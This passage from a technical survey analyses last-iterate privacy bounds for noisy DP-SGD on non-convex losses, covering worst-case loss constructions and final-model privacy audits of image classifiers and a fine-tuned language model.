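Noise in the weights raises the loss most in directions of high curvature. Output perturbation adds the same amount of noise in every direction. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the loss, which moves the minimum least in directions of high curvature. When noise is added at every step, later gradient steps correct part of the earlier noise, and they correct more of it where the curvature is higher. This may be one reason why well-tuned noisy gradient descent has beaten output perturbation even on small strongly convex problems.

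## Non-convex training inside a bounded set

Altschuler and Talwar's plateau depends on convexity, which ensures that a step on shared records never widens the gap between two runs. Neural network losses are not convex, so such a step can push the two runs' weights apart. Projection onto a ball of radius R still keeps the weights within D = 2R of each other, and several researchers have tried to prove that this limit alone caps the privacy loss.

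### How a small gap grows

Let w and v be the weights of two runs, and let u be the difference between their gradients on a shared record. The convex proof relied on ⟨u, w − v⟩ never being negative. Without convexity, only smoothness remains. It gives ‖u‖ ≤ β‖w − v‖, and therefore

‖w − v − ηu‖ ≤ (1 + ηβ)‖w − v‖.

The bound is exact for the loss −(β/2)‖w‖², which peaks at the origin. The gradient is −βw, so each step multiplies the weights by 1 + ηβ, and two runs on opposite sides of the peak move apart. Clipping does not change the bound, because it never increases the distance between two gradients.

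With ηβ = 0.01, 1,000 steps can multiply a gap by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A batch of 50 makes the first gap 50 times smaller. In the convex case that reduction lasted for the whole run, but here growth at this rate cancels it after about 390 steps.

Two steps of length at most ηL can add at most 2ηL to a gap, so the bound on the gap grows linearly once it exceeds 2L/β. For L = β = 1, η = 0.01 and a ball of radius 1, 2L/β equals the ball's diameter, D = 2. The bound reaches this value about 460 steps after the first use of the replaced record with single-record batches, and after about 860 steps with batches of 50. From then on, the only bound on the gap is D, which is too large to be useful for output perturbation.

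Hardt and colleagues proved that the gap between the two runs grows more slowly when step sizes shrink as a/t. A gap that opens at step t₀ then grows by a factor of roughly (T/t₀)^(aβ) by step T. With aβ = 1, a gap that opens at step 100 grows about tenfold by step 1,000. Gaps from the first few steps still become very large, so their proof relies on the replaced record probably not being sampled that early. This is enough to show that the average effect of one record on the loss grows more slowly than T. A privacy proof would have to include the chance of early sampling in δ, and that chance is 1/n for the first step alone, which is too high.

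Smoothness can also reduce sensitivity, because a record's gradient can change only slightly between two passes if the weights have moved only slightly. *Momentum Aggregation for Private Non-convex ERM* (Tran and Cutkosky, 2022) uses this in a version of SGD that takes steps of fixed length along a running average of past gradients. The algorithm adds noise to a binary tree of partial sums, in which each gradient affects only about log₂ T sums. Every intermediate model is private, so the proof doesn't need a bound on the gap between the final weights.

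Non-convex training may never find the minimum, so "Momentum Aggregation for Private Non-convex ERM" measures success by how small the gradient of the average loss becomes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its bound on the gradient's length with 10,000 records, 10,000 weights and ε = 1 is about 0.046, compared with 0.1 for earlier methods, and reaching it takes about 460 passes over the data.

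### Chien and Li's bound

Suppose the trainer clips each gradient to norm C, adds noise at every step, projects the weights onto a convex set of diameter D and releases only the final model. Write s = ησ for the standard deviation of the noise that each step adds to each weight. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, proved that the privacy loss levels off even if the loss function is only smooth. For full batches, a slightly simplified form of their bound on the Rényi loss at order α is

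(α/(2s²)) · [ m(2ηC/n)²/p + G²/((1 − p)(c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + … + c⁻²ᵐ)) ], with c = 1 + ηβ.

The analyst can choose any number of final steps m up to T and any share p of the noise variance, between 0 and 1, to assign to the first term. In the full theorem, this share can differ from step to step.

As in Altschuler and Talwar's proof, the first term covers the replaced record's gradients during the last m steps, and the second covers the gap between the runs when those steps begin. That gap is at most G, and each later step now multiplies what remains of it by c before adding new noise. After j steps, the same amount of noise therefore hides only c⁻ʲ as much of the original gap.

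G is at most D. It is also at most the sum of all the earlier contributions, each multiplied by its growth,

(2ηC/n) · (1 + c + … + c^(T−m−1)).

With η = β = 0.1, C = 1, n = 10,000 and D = 2, this sum reaches D after about 700 steps. For random batches of 100, the corresponding bound reaches D after about 240 steps, because it must cover the case where a record is in every batch.

If m = T, the gap G is zero and only ordinary accounting remains, so the bound is never worse than ordinary accounting. The bound also holds for convex losses with bounded gradients, with c = 1, and for λ-strongly convex ones, with c = 1 − ηλ. In the strongly convex case, G never exceeds 2L/(λn). This limit is 0.02 in the earlier example with λ = 0.01, whereas Altschuler and Talwar's proof uses D = 2. With this limit on G, the bound for full batches levels off at about 0.0012α, close to the exact worst case of 0.001α.

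### What is left once the gap reaches D

For non-convex losses c is above 1, so the series c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + … never exceeds 1/(c² − 1), however many steps it covers. Once G = D, the bound is therefore at least

αD²(c² − 1)/(2s²).

The simplest alternative is to ignore the training history and add noise of standard deviation s to the finished weights, which differ by at most D between any two runs. This has a privacy loss of αD²/(2s²). Chien and Li's bound can be lower only if c² is below 2, which requires ηβ to be below about 0.41. With ηβ = 0.01, their bound is about 50 times lower.

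Even a bound 50 times lower may give no useful guarantee. In the example with σ = 0.2, so that s = 0.02, scaling noise to the diameter gives a privacy loss of 5,000α, and the new bound levels off at about 100α. At δ = 0.00001, these give ε of about 5,500 and 170. Ordinary accounting for random batches of 100 adds at most 0.000002α per step, so it stays below 100α for the first 50 million steps, or 500,000 passes over the data.

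The plateau is roughly αβD²/(ησ²), which does not contain n. More records help at a fixed number of steps, because ordinary accounting improves, but they do not lower the plateau as they do in the convex case, where it is proportional to D/n. For full batches, the number of steps before the ball starts to help also grows in proportion to n², rather than n as in the convex case.

Chien and Li illustrate their theorem with n = 5, D = 1, C = 2, s = 1 and ηβ = 0.1. With five records, one record has so much influence that after about 156 steps ordinary accounting reaches 0.5α, the loss for noise scaled to D. The formula above levels off at about 0.28α, but this improvement comes from a setting where the noise in a single step is as large as the whole set of allowed weights.

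### Losses that are not smooth

Chien and Li also replace smoothness with a weaker condition. A gradient is *Hölder continuous* of order q, for some q between 0 and 1, if

‖∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v)‖ ≤ M‖u − v‖^q.

The condition with order q = 1 is ordinary smoothness. A loss with derivative |x|^(1/3) satisfies only the weaker condition. Its derivative is infinitely steep at zero, so no β exists, but the condition holds with q = 1/3 and M of about 1.59.

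A shared step can now widen a gap from z to z + ηMz^q. With q = 1/2 and ηM = 0.01, a gap of 1 grows by 1%, while a gap of 0.0001 doubles. Because the growth factor depends on the size of the gap, the bound has no simple formula and the analyst has to minimize it numerically. Any choice of the free quantities that satisfies the constraints gives a valid bound, even if it isn't the best one.

As q approaches zero, the condition requires only that two gradients differ by at most a constant, which clipping already ensures. The bound then does not improve on the better of ordinary accounting and noise scaled to D.

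They trained a two-layer neural network with 64 hidden units on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements. At each point of training, they drew 100 random weight vectors from a ball of radius 1 around the current weights and recorded the largest ratio of the change in the gradient to ‖u − v‖^q. They took the maximum over 20 starting points as M. Some values of q below 1 gave a lower privacy bound than q = 1, but values that were too small made the bound worse.

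This does not give the network a privacy guarantee, because a maximum over samples can miss the worst case, as with Hyland and Tople's measured gaps. The network has about 500 weights, and in that many dimensions more than 99% of a ball's volume lies within 1% of its surface. The samples therefore measure how the gradient changes over a distance of about 1 and give little information about small gaps. A network with ReLU activations would fail the condition for every q, because its gradient can jump. Chien and Li call the experiment a proof of concept and do not claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general.

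### Three other bounds

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, need neither convexity nor smoothness. They observe that clipping and projection keep any two updated weight vectors within D + 2ηC of each other before the noise arrives. Let θ be the value of δ that one noisy release of two such points would have at the chosen ε. If the batch lacks the replaced record, which happens with probability 1 − b/n, the step multiplies the current δ by at most θ. If the batch contains the record, they bound the new δ by θ. Over many steps δ approaches

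(b/n)θ / (1 − (1 − b/n)θ).

With D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, s = 1 and b/n = 0.001, the values in the paper's example, θ is about 0.58 at ε = 3 and δ levels off at 0.0014. This δ is too high for a dataset of more than a few hundred records. At δ = 0.00001, ε levels off at about 11, compared with about 17 for a single noisy release. Keeping the sampling secret lowers ε, but the noise in a single step must still be large enough to hide most of the set. With full batches the advantage of sampling disappears, because δ then equals θ.

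They also analyse training without projection, where a penalty shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step. The proof compares this run with a hypothetical one that projects onto a ball large enough that the projection almost never acts. Noise with standard deviation s in each of d dimensions typically has length s√d, so the ball must grow with the number of weights. They could not establish, even numerically, that the resulting bound levels off.

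Kong and Ribero (2025), in *Privacy of the last iterate in cyclically-traversed DP-SGD on nonconvex composite losses*, study batches in a fixed order. They measure how far a loss is from convex by the smallest μ for which adding (μ/2)‖w‖² makes it convex. Without clipping, a step stretches a gap by at most

c = √(1 + 2ημ(1 + μ/(2(β + μ)))).

Unlike 1 + ηβ, this factor approaches 1 as the loss becomes convex. With ηβ = 0.01 and μ = β/100, it multiplies a gap by about 1.1 over 1,000 steps, compared with about 21,000 for 1 + ηβ.

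Their theorem for a bounded set gives a Rényi loss of at most (α/(2s²))(cD + 2ηC/b)². This amounts to hiding the whole gap behind the noise of the last step, so it is always larger than the loss for noise scaled to D. Their theorem without a bounded set gives

4α(ηC/(bs))² · (1 + kφ), where φ = 1/(1 + c⁻² + … + c^(−2(n/b − 1))),

which grows with the number of passes k. It can still be much better than ordinary accounting, which gives 2kα(ηC/(bs))² for batches in a fixed order. With η = β = μ = 0.1, n = 10,000, b = 100 and s = 0.02, φ is about 0.027:

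| Passes | Ordinary accounting, fixed order | Kong and Ribero, no clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1α | 0.015α |
| 200 | 1α | 0.063α |
| 2,000 | 10α | 0.54α |

Noise from later steps in each pass hides most of the record's earlier effect, even though the loss is not convex. Secret random batches with ordinary accounting do slightly better, with a privacy bound of 0.4α after 2,000 passes.

The improvement requires a known β and a known bound C on every record's gradient without clipping, such as the bound that Lipschitz networks provide. With clipping, Kong and Ribero can prove only a stretching factor of √2 · c. Then φ is above one half, and the privacy bound is higher than the one from ordinary accounting for any number of passes.

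Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, provide closed formulas for smooth losses and random batches. Without a bounded set, their bound on the privacy loss after T steps is

8αC²T/(pn²σ²)

when the noise is large enough, with p below 1. This falls with n but is no better than ordinary accounting, which gives the same formula with p = 1. With a bounded set, their bound is

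8αC²/(pn²σ²) + α(1 + ηβ)²D²/(2s²(1 − p)).

The bound doesn't grow with T, but its D² term does not fall with n and is always larger than the loss for noise scaled to D.

The next table shows ε after very many steps under each of the bounds for bounded sets, for the running example with D = 2, η = β = 0.1, C = 1, σ = 0.2, n = 10,000, b = 100 and δ = 0.00001.

| Analysis | Condition on the loss | Batches | ε |
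|---|---|---|---|
| Altschuler and Talwar | convex and smooth | random | 4.7 |
| Chien and Li | smooth | random | 170 |
| Noise scaled to D | none | any | 5,500 |
| Kong and Ribero | smooth, μ = β | fixed order | 5,600 |
| Liang and colleagues | smooth | random | 5,600 |
| Asoodeh and Diaz | none | random | 6,400 |

Liang and colleagues tested their theory by attacking an image classifier trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The measured leakage was lower with a smaller bounded set and tended to stabilize as training continued, as their bound predicts. But the noise in each averaged gradient had a standard deviation of only 0.002, while one clipped record could change that average by 0.2 with batches of 100. The formula gives an ε in the billions for these settings, so the experiment supports the predicted trend but doesn't test the size of the bound.

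### How loose the bounds may be

Chien and Li conjecture that their bound is fairly tight, because for convex losses it reduces to Altschuler and Talwar's, which has a matching lower bound up to constants. Liang and colleagues leave open whether their bound is tight. Asoodeh and Diaz point out that convexity and smoothness would improve their bound, since the updates would bring weights closer together before noise is added.

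The hilltop loss −(β/2)‖w‖² suggests that the floor can be far too high. Suppose the replaced record's loss also has a constant slope of L in one dataset and −L in the other. Without projection onto the ball, the final weights are exactly Gaussian, and the privacy loss for full batches can be calculated. In the running example it levels off at about 0.0001α, one millionth of the 100α floor. Each step stretches the earlier noise and the earlier gap between the two runs by the same factor, so the noise keeps hiding the record.

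On a hilltop, two runs with the same noise end up far apart only if that noise leaves them almost exactly balanced at the top, which is rare. The general proof can't use this rarity because it assumes the largest gap that any sequence of noise could produce. But the hilltop is a favourable loss, and for some other losses, hiding the intermediate models gives no protection.

### Doing without projection and clipping

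If the loss itself pulls distant weights back together, the trainer may not need a ball. Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy of Noisy (S)GD under Heavy-Tailed Perturbations*, assume that the loss is *dissipative*, which means that for some positive constants κ and K

⟨∇ℓ(u) − ∇ℓ(v), u − v⟩ ≥ κ‖u − v‖² − K.

With K = 0, the condition would be strong convexity. With K above zero, the loss can have local maxima and minima, but gradient steps still move weights that are far apart towards each other. Any loss that is strongly convex outside some ball satisfies the condition. The gradients may grow with the weights, provided that the data are bounded with high probability.

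The noise can be Gaussian or *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian and the variance is infinite. The proof treats training as a random process whose dependence on its starting point shrinks geometrically. Replacing one record changes the distribution of each step by an amount proportional to 1/n. The effect of each change also shrinks geometrically over later steps, so the total stays below a fixed bound regardless of the number of steps. This gives a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ proportional to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, without projection or clipping.

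Even with ε = 0, a guarantee is weak when δ is about 1/n. An algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies it with δ = 1/n, because replacing one record changes the output with probability 1/n. The constant in front of 1/n also matters. In *Rényi Differential Privacy for Heavy-Tailed SDEs via Fractional Poincaré Inequalities* (Dupuis, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2025), it grows as d^((1 + a)/2), where d is the number of weights and a is the tail index, which is 2 for Gaussian noise and lower for heavier tails. For 100 weights and a = 1.5, this factor is about 316.

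Dupuis and colleagues prove Rényi bounds for heavy-tailed noise that depend much less on d. In the same example, the corresponding factor for δ is about 1.8, although another quantity in their formula may also depend on d. If the trainer also adds some Gaussian noise, the dependence on d disappears. The Rényi bounds fall as 1/n², whereas the bound for bounded sets has a D² floor.

These bounds require a limit on how much a single record can change the gradient, which usually means clipping. They also require the distribution of the weights to satisfy a *fractional Poincaré inequality*, which ensures that the influence of earlier steps fades. Without this inequality, the bounds grow with the number of steps. Dupuis and colleagues analyse when the discrete-time algorithm satisfies it, but anyone training a model would still need to verify it for their particular loss.

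### Projection and noise that cancels across steps

Projection can also interfere with noise that is designed to cancel across steps. Some newer versions of DP-SGD subtract a fraction of the previous step's noise at every step, so less noise accumulates in the weights. If the fraction is 0.9, the total noise after 1,000 steps is about 3.3 times that of one step, compared with 32 times for independent noise of the same size. Because consecutive noise vectors are correlated, the same privacy guarantee requires more noise per step, which offsets part of this reduction.

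The cancellation works only if the earlier noise is still in the weights. Suppose a single weight is at 0.9 in a ball of radius 1 and the noise adds 0.5. Projection moves the weight from 1.4 back to 1. If the next step subtracts the full 0.5, the weight ends at 0.5 instead of returning to 0.9. The privacy guarantee is unaffected, but the correction has introduced an error of 0.4 into the model.

Wang, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise*, when proving that such training reaches a low loss. Their networks learn the shape of the function on each connection, and the loss behaves well only near the starting weights, so the algorithm projects onto a ball around them. The projection prevented the proof from using the cancellation directly. They got around this by showing that,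 for suitable step sizes and network widths, with high probability the weights stay inside the ball and the projection never acts. They did not measure how much an active projection would reduce accuracy.

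## Loss functions for which hiding the intermediate models does not help

For smooth losses in a bounded set, Chien and Li proved that the privacy loss of the final model levels off, though usually at a level too high to be useful. Without a bounded set, no such result can hold for every loss. In 2024, researchers constructed losses for which the final weights reveal as much about a record as all the intermediate models together. Hiding the earlier models therefore doesn't improve privacy for these losses, and ordinary accounting is exact. Here σ is again the noise multiplier of DP-SGD, and neighbouring datasets differ by one added record.

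### One weight that stores the whole run

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) defines a loss for a model with a single weight. One dataset contains only zeros, and the other contains the same zeros plus one record with the value 1. In units where the step size and the clipping norm are both 1, each step adds a noisy sum v to the weight. This sum has standard deviation σ, and its mean is 1 if the batch contains the extra record and 0 if it doesn't.

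An attacker who sees every intermediate model can work out v for each step. The best attack adds up the log-likelihood ratios

r(v) = ln(q · e^((2v − 1)/(2σ²)) + 1 − q), where q = b/n,

and guesses that the extra record was there if the total is large. An attacker who sees only the final model normally can't do this, because the weight contains just the sum of all the v's. With Annamalai's loss, the training steps themselves compute the total and keep it in the higher digits of the weight, while the latest v takes up the lower digits. Each step works as follows:

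1. Rounding the weight to the nearest 10 gives the stored total, and the remainder is v.
2. The gradient function computes r(v), rounds it up to two decimal places and multiplies it by 1,000.
3. The gradients in the batch together add this number to the weight and subtract v, which clears the lower digits for the next noisy sum.

For example, suppose q = 0.1, σ = 1 and the weight is 122. The stored total is 120, which stands for 0.12, and v is 2. Since r(2) is about 0.30, the gradients add 300 and subtract 2, so the weight becomes 420 plus the next noisy sum. After the last step, the attacker applies the same function to the released weight once more and divides by 1,000. Apart from rounding, this gives the total that an attacker with every intermediate model would compute.

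Clipping doesn't prevent this, because each of the b records in the batch contributes only 298/b to the change of 298. But the batch has to be enormous, because under Poisson sampling its size typically differs from b by about √b, which puts the change off by about 298/√b. That error is about 3 when b = 10,000, which is more than the noise, and about 0.01 when b is a billion.

Annamalai therefore used 10 billion zeros, and ran DP-SGD 5,000 times with the extra record and 5,000 times without it. The runs took 100 steps at q = 0.1 or 1,024 steps at q = 0.01, with noise set to give a theoretical ε of 1, 2, 4 or 10. The measured ε matched the theoretical value to within two standard deviations in every case. It was sometimes slightly higher because Annamalai left out confidence intervals.

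Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, store the history in many weights instead of many digits. At each step, their update moves every weight one place along the vector and multiplies it by a large constant. The planted record only affects the first weight, so the final vector holds a separate noisy copy of what happened at each step. If the constant is 10, later noise adds only about 1% to the variance of each copy. A penalty term produces the shift, and the trainer doesn't clip the penalty's gradient because the penalty doesn't depend on the data. However, no smooth penalty has exactly this gradient, because its matrix of second derivatives would have to be symmetric, and the shift's matrix isn't. Another version uses specially chosen training records instead of a penalty to store the history, and it also reached the ε of ordinary accounting.

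### Planted gradients in real networks

*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) audits ordinary networks with worst-case gradients. The attacker knows the data, the starting weights and the batches, but sees only the final model. Before training, the attacker picks one weight at random and plants a gradient of length C that affects only that weight. After training, the attacker checks how far the weight moved.

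This works well in large networks because the other records barely disturb the chosen weight. If a gradient of length C is spread evenly over the ResNet's 11 million weights, each entry is about C/3,300, so a batch of 128 records moves the chosen weight by at most 0.04C. In a network with only 68 weights, the other records matter much more, so the attacker first simulates the training and then picks the weight that moves least.

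The attacker planted the gradient 250 times, at every step, every fifth step or every 25th step. The noise multiplier was 4, which gives a theoretical ε of about 24 in all three cases. When the attacker planted the gradient at every step, the audited ε matched the theoretical value for the large networks and nearly matched it for the small one. This agrees with the calculation for the straight-line loss, where hiding the intermediate models does not improve privacy with full batches.

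The measured ε fell below the theoretical value when the gradient was planted at every fifth step, and fell further when it was planted at every 25th. The steps in between add noise to the chosen weight without adding any signal. If they did nothing else, even the best attack would find an ε of only about 8.6 for every fifth step and 3.3 for every 25th. Ordinary records appear even less often. With batches of 128, a CIFAR-10 image is in about one batch out of 390.

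The published figures are somewhat too high, because Cebere and colleagues chose the attack's decision threshold on the same scores from which they calculated ε. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated audits with a known answer and found that this method overstated the true privacy loss in up to 19.4% of cases, although it claims an error rate of 5%. They then repeated the audit of the small network, with a gradient at every step and 5,000 training runs, and corrected for the selection:

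| Theoretical ε | Original method | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| 12 | 10.57 | 9.86 |
| 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The correction matters most at low ε. At higher values, the audit still finds most of the theoretical loss.

### One use of a record, followed by many steps

A stronger attacker can also choose how the other records' gradients respond to the planted gradient. Cebere and colleagues model this with a single weight and a planted gradient that acts only at the first step. The loss has a peak halfway between the weight's average positions with and without the planted gradient. At every later step, all b other records push the weight away from the peak with full force. If the planted gradient has moved the weight across the peak, the later steps move it further in the same direction.

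The push from the batch has length C and the noise has standard deviation σC/b, so the ratio b/σ determines which is larger. Cebere and colleagues tested batches of 1 to 16 records and noise multipliers from 1 to 8, over 25 steps. With batches of 16, the measured privacy loss was as high at the end as after the first step, for every noise level. With smaller batches and more noise, it fell but then levelled off above zero. For a convex loss function, it would keep falling towards zero.

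The printed equations are a problem because they divide the noise by b at every step except the first. With b = 16, the 24 later steps therefore add only 9% to the variance from the first step. An audit using these equations would find almost no gain from hiding the intermediate models, even with a loss that doesn't react to the planted gradient.

A rough calculation with equal noise at every step supports the same conclusion for large batches. If the other records push the weight away from the peak in proportion to its distance, up to the clipping limit, one step can stretch the outcome of the first step by a factor of about 1 + b/(4σ), making it much larger than the noise that follows. In the earlier example, with b = 1,000, σ = 0.75 and 5,000 steps, this factor is about 334, and roughly 96% of the Rényi loss from the first step would remain at the end.

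### Where the two papers disagree

Annamalai concludes that hiding the intermediate models cannot improve the guarantee of DP-SGD for non-convex losses in general. Cebere and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion for large batches. But they object that Annamalai's construction implicitly assumes a batch that is large relative to the noise, so it does not account for possible gains with small batches, which they consider important in practice.

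The two results are compatible. One counterexample rules out a theorem that covers every loss and every batch size, but Annamalai says that the construction needs a very large dataset and that common losses may behave differently. A theorem limited to small batches is still possible, though the evidence for it is weaker because it consists of an attack that lost power. Cebere and colleagues checked numerically that their peak was in the best position, but only for two-step training, and another loss might preserve more over 25 steps.

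Small batches in their sense are also rare in practice. Their audit found no gain at b = 16 and σ = 8, where b/σ is 2. At that ratio, the noise in each coordinate of the averaged gradient has standard deviation C/2, which is too much to train a large network. The two DP-SGD runs calibrated to ε = 1 have b/σ of about 1,300 and 4,400. If hiding the intermediate models helps in such runs, it must be because the loss of a real network is far from the worst case.

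### Why the convergent bounds still hold

None of these constructions contradicts the bounds that level off, because each one breaks at least one of their assumptions.

| Construction | Smooth, with a small step size? | Are the weights bounded? | Effect of adding a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gradient at every step (straight-line loss) | yes | no | the privacy loss levels off |
| Stored total (Annamalai) | no | in practice | none, if the total fits inside |
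| Shifted weights (Steinke and colleagues) | no | no | later noise gradually hides the older copies |
| Loss with a peak (Cebere and colleagues) | no | no | small, because the weight stays on its side of the peak |

Altschuler and Talwar's theorem covers the straight-line loss as soon as the trainer adds a ball.

Annamalai's gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes, so it isn't smooth. Smoothing the jumps would not be enough to make the convergent bound useful. In the example with v = 2, changing v by 0.01 changes the stored total by about 3.3, so a step stretches small differences by a factor of more than 300. Chien and Li's bound improves on noise scaled to the diameter D only if that factor is less than about 1.41.

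Projection doesn't help much against Annamalai's loss either. In the runs with ε = 10, the weight should rarely exceed 20,000 in absolute value, so projecting onto a ball of that radius would almost never change it. The projection would still bound the privacy loss, since two runs can't be more than D = 40,000 apart, but with noise of standard deviation 1 per step, the bound is about 800 million times α. A ball of radius 5 would be too small to hold the higher digits, so projecting onto it would destroy the stored total.

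The gradient jumps at the peak of the loss used by Cebere and colleagues. They point out that suitable scaling can remove the jump, but the slope must still reverse within roughly the width of the noise. This makes ηβ about as large as b/σ, so a batch that is large relative to the noise and a step size that is large relative to 1/β are the same condition here.

If ηβ is small, hiding the intermediate models does protect a record that the trainer uses only once. By the argument behind Chien and Li's theorem, at most a fraction 1 − 1/(1 + ηβ)² of the Rényi loss from that use remains after many later steps. This bound is about 2% for ηβ = 0.01, but the remaining losses add up when the trainer uses the record repeatedly.

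### Final-model audits of ordinary training

The losses above are artificial, and audits of ordinary networks usually find much less leakage. Steinke and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers to accuracies of 78% to 80%, 512 with a planted image and 512 without it. They also fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma 2 on a set of conversations and planted tokens that don't otherwise occur in the data. The attacker saw only the final model.

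| Model | Batch size | ε by ordinary accounting | ε for a straight-line loss | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The column for a straight-line loss shows a shortcut that Steinke and colleagues propose, which treats every gradient as constant. The final weights would then contain one contribution for each batch that included the record, plus noise of standard deviation σ√T in units of C. Comparing this with noise alone gives the exact ε for the final model in that case. Smaller batches greatly raise the ε from ordinary accounting but hardly change the straight-line ε or the measured one, so Steinke and colleagues suggest that large batches may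 not be necessary for privacy.

The straight-line figure is not a guarantee, however, because even a quadratic penalty can push the true ε slightly above it. In a three-step example, the true ε was 2.274 and the straight-line figure was 2.222. For losses that store the whole history, the true ε reaches the value given by ordinary accounting. A trainer who used the straight-line figure to choose a small batch would have proof only of an ε of 14 or 26.

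*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) audited smaller networks trained for 100 passes at a theoretical ε of 10, with 200 models for each dataset. The audits used three kinds of planted image and were repeated with a filter that removes unusual records during training.

| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with filter | MNIST | MNIST with filter |
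|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered until the model predicts a chosen class | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Random wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

These figures rely on the same threshold selection that Dorseuil and colleagues criticise, so the properly supported values are lower still.

After each pass, the filter drops the five records with the largest gradient entries in each class. A record's score depends only on that record and the noisy weights, so neighbouring datasets remain neighbours after filtering, and the theoretical ε stays at 10. Test accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of 25 comparisons. But the filter can increase leakage. Modi and colleagues planted 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out.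 The filter removed only the larger ones, and the measured ε for the planted gradients as a group rose from 4.43 to 27.26.

Low measurements could mean either that ordinary networks protect their data or that the attacks are too weak. In the experiments by Cebere and colleagues, planted gradients revealed much more than the usual mislabelled images. Steinke and colleagues found the opposite with randomly sampled batches and real training data, possibly because their planted gradient was in fewer batches. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), a tight audit with a planted example and only the final model is still a research goal. Audits that need just one training run are even less tight, reaching at most about 4.5 at a theoretical ε of 8, even with access to every intermediate model.

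The starting weights can close most of the gap between measured and theoretical ε. In 2024, Annamalai and De Cristofaro fine-tuned the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier from weights they had chosen to make the planted image as visible as possible. They did not use subsampling. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated this audit with 500 models for each dataset. After correction, they measured ε values of 0.16, 1.01, 2.74 and 8.06 for theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 10.

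This matters in practice for anyone who fine-tunes a model from an untrusted source. Cebere and colleagues cite Feng and Tramèr, who showed that someone who controls a network's architecture and starting weights can make a chosen input produce a gradient concentrated almost entirely in one weight throughout training. Such an input behaves much like the planted gradients in the audits.
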